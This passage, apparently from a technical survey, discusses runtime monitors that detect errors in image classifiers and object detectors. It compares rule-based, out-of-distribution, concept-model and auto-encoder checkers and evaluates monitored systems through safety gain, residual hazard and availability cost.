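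The rules worked better on a small network than on a large one. For handwritten digits, with a layer of 32 neurons, Gopinath and colleagues give an example of a rule for errors with 80% precision and 30% recall on held-out images. For the CLIP layer with 263,168 activations, they had only 348 pictures to learn from, and the model got 48 of them wrong. Learning the rules took 81 seconds, and the rules made no mistakes on those pictures. On 149 new pictures, the rule for errors flagged four of the 49 wrong predictions and seven of the 100 correct ones. The rule for correct predictions accepted 69 of the correct predictions and 34 of the wrong ones, or 69% of each.

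Gopinath and colleagues write that the CLIP rules show potential, but these test results don't support that. With so many activations and so few pictures, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the pictures used to fit it by chance. Pooling the activations first, or collecting many more errors, would test the method more fairly.

A larger family of detectors measures how unlike ordinary data an input is, for example by its distance from the nearest known representations. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 that work on a trained classifier. Some read activations, while others need only the logits or the softmax probabilities, so an operator can use them without access to hidden layers. Such methods don't require retraining or the original training data, though some need a sample of ordinary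 inputs for comparison. All 16 did poorly overall against deliberate attacks.

These detectors are useful when a system receives an unfamiliar kind of input, such as a picture of a camel given to a classifier for wolves, huskies and trucks. They are much less useful for catching mistakes on familiar inputs, as Zimmermann and colleagues showed in their comparison for people the system had failed to detect.

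### A separate model as the checker

A checker with its own encoder can give a different result from a network whose representation is misleading. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using ordinary pictures and copies with altered brightness. One monitor checked for unusual features in the classifier's own layers. The other applied the same method to a separate auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce pictures, and used no information from the classifier. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

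| Source of the features | Errors flagged | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 23% | 23% |
| Separate auto-encoder | 57% | 45% |

The monitor on the classifier's own features flagged correct and wrong predictions equally often, so it was no better than flagging at random. The separate monitor, which had its own encoder, was somewhat informative but flagged nearly half of the correct predictions. Its encoder had the same structure as the classifier's convolutional layers, so it added about as much computation as those layers use.

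Keser and colleagues use a separate model with readable concepts. When an object detector draws a box and labels it "person", their program cuts out the box and gives it to the concept model with the edge layer. If the concept model predicts another class, the program raises an alarm, and a reviewer can look at the scores for arms and legs. The checker needs only the picture and the box, so it would also work with a hosted object detector.

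The researchers trained the concept model on Broden, a dataset with labels for parts, and then applied it to street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They counted a box from the object detector as false if it did not overlap enough with any labelled object of its class. They also tested a version of the concept model fine-tuned on the detector's boxes, labelled as right or false.

| Boxes checked | Precision | Recall |
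|---|---|---|
| Cars, without fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Cars, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrians, without fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrians, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Without fine-tuning, the checker missed nearly all the false boxes, partly because many of them contain part of a real car or person and are just too small or in the wrong place. Fine-tuning helped greatly, but it used the object detector's errors on about 3,700 frames. This made the checker partly specific to that detector, so it would need new tests after the detector was updated. The paper doesn't report what share of the boxes were false. If most of the pedestrian boxes were false, flagging every box would have given similar figures.

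The checker can't catch a pedestrian that the object detector missed, because it examines only the boxes the detector draws. The two models can also make the same mistakes despite being trained separately, since fog or darkness can mislead both. But a strong second model can still be worth running, and CLIP probably would have been in Hu and colleagues' study of ResNet18's errors.

| Method | Reads | Data for fitting | Errors it can reveal | After a model update |
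|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detectors | Activations | Concept labels | Predictions that break a rule | Refit and retest |
| Neuron patterns | On-off states in one layer | Training images | Predictions with a pattern new to the class | Rebuild and retest |
| Prophecy's rules | Activations | Right and wrong predictions | Errors similar to earlier ones | Refit and retest |
| Unfamiliar-input detectors | Activations, logits or probabilities | Often a sample of ordinary inputs | Errors on unusual inputs | Recompute and retest |
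| Separate concept model | The input and the prediction | Part and class labels | Errors that the two models don't share | Retest, and refit if fine-tuned on the network's errors |

### Evaluating the network and the monitor together

Guerin and colleagues evaluate the network and its monitor as one system, because a monitor's detection rate doesn't show what happens after an alarm. They use three measures. Safety gain is the harm that the monitor prevents. Residual hazard is the harm that remains compared with a perfect network. Availability cost is the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

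If all of a classifier's errors are equally serious, each of the three measures is a share of all predictions. In the example with 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, the safety gain is 0.42%, the residual hazard is 0.58% and the availability cost is 4.81%. In practice, some errors are more serious than others. Guerin and colleagues note that misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

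A monitor tested in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, stopped the car if the picture had too little contrast or if bounding boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. It did well on individual frames, flagging about 76% of the faulty ones and 9% of the others. Over whole drives, however, it avoided only half of the accidents (about four of eight in 53 drives) and cut availability by 80%. A single alarm, even a false one, stopped the car for the rest of the drive. Slowing the car instead might have reduced availability much less.

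A false alarm can also be dangerous. In one test of emergency landing for drones, the monitor rejected unsafe landing zones, and if no zone was left, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when judged by the zones it rejected, but about a third when judged by where the drone would land, because it sometimes rejected the only safe zone.

Human review needs the same kind of evaluation. People in the survey by Nanda and colleagues were right on 83% of the flagged pictures, while the network was right on only 48%, so using their labels for those pictures would raise overall accuracy from 89% to about 92%. On the stronger network with 100 errors, 92% of the flagged predictions are right, so reviewers who are right 83% of the time would lower its accuracy from 99.0% to 98.5%.

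Careful reviewers with larger pictures should do better than that, but they would have to be right on more than 92% of the flagged cases to improve the system. A fallback model would have to meet the same standard, and it should be tested on flagged cases because its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them. If it needs ten times as much computation per prediction as the first model, sending it 523 of every 10,000 predictions raises the total computation by about half.
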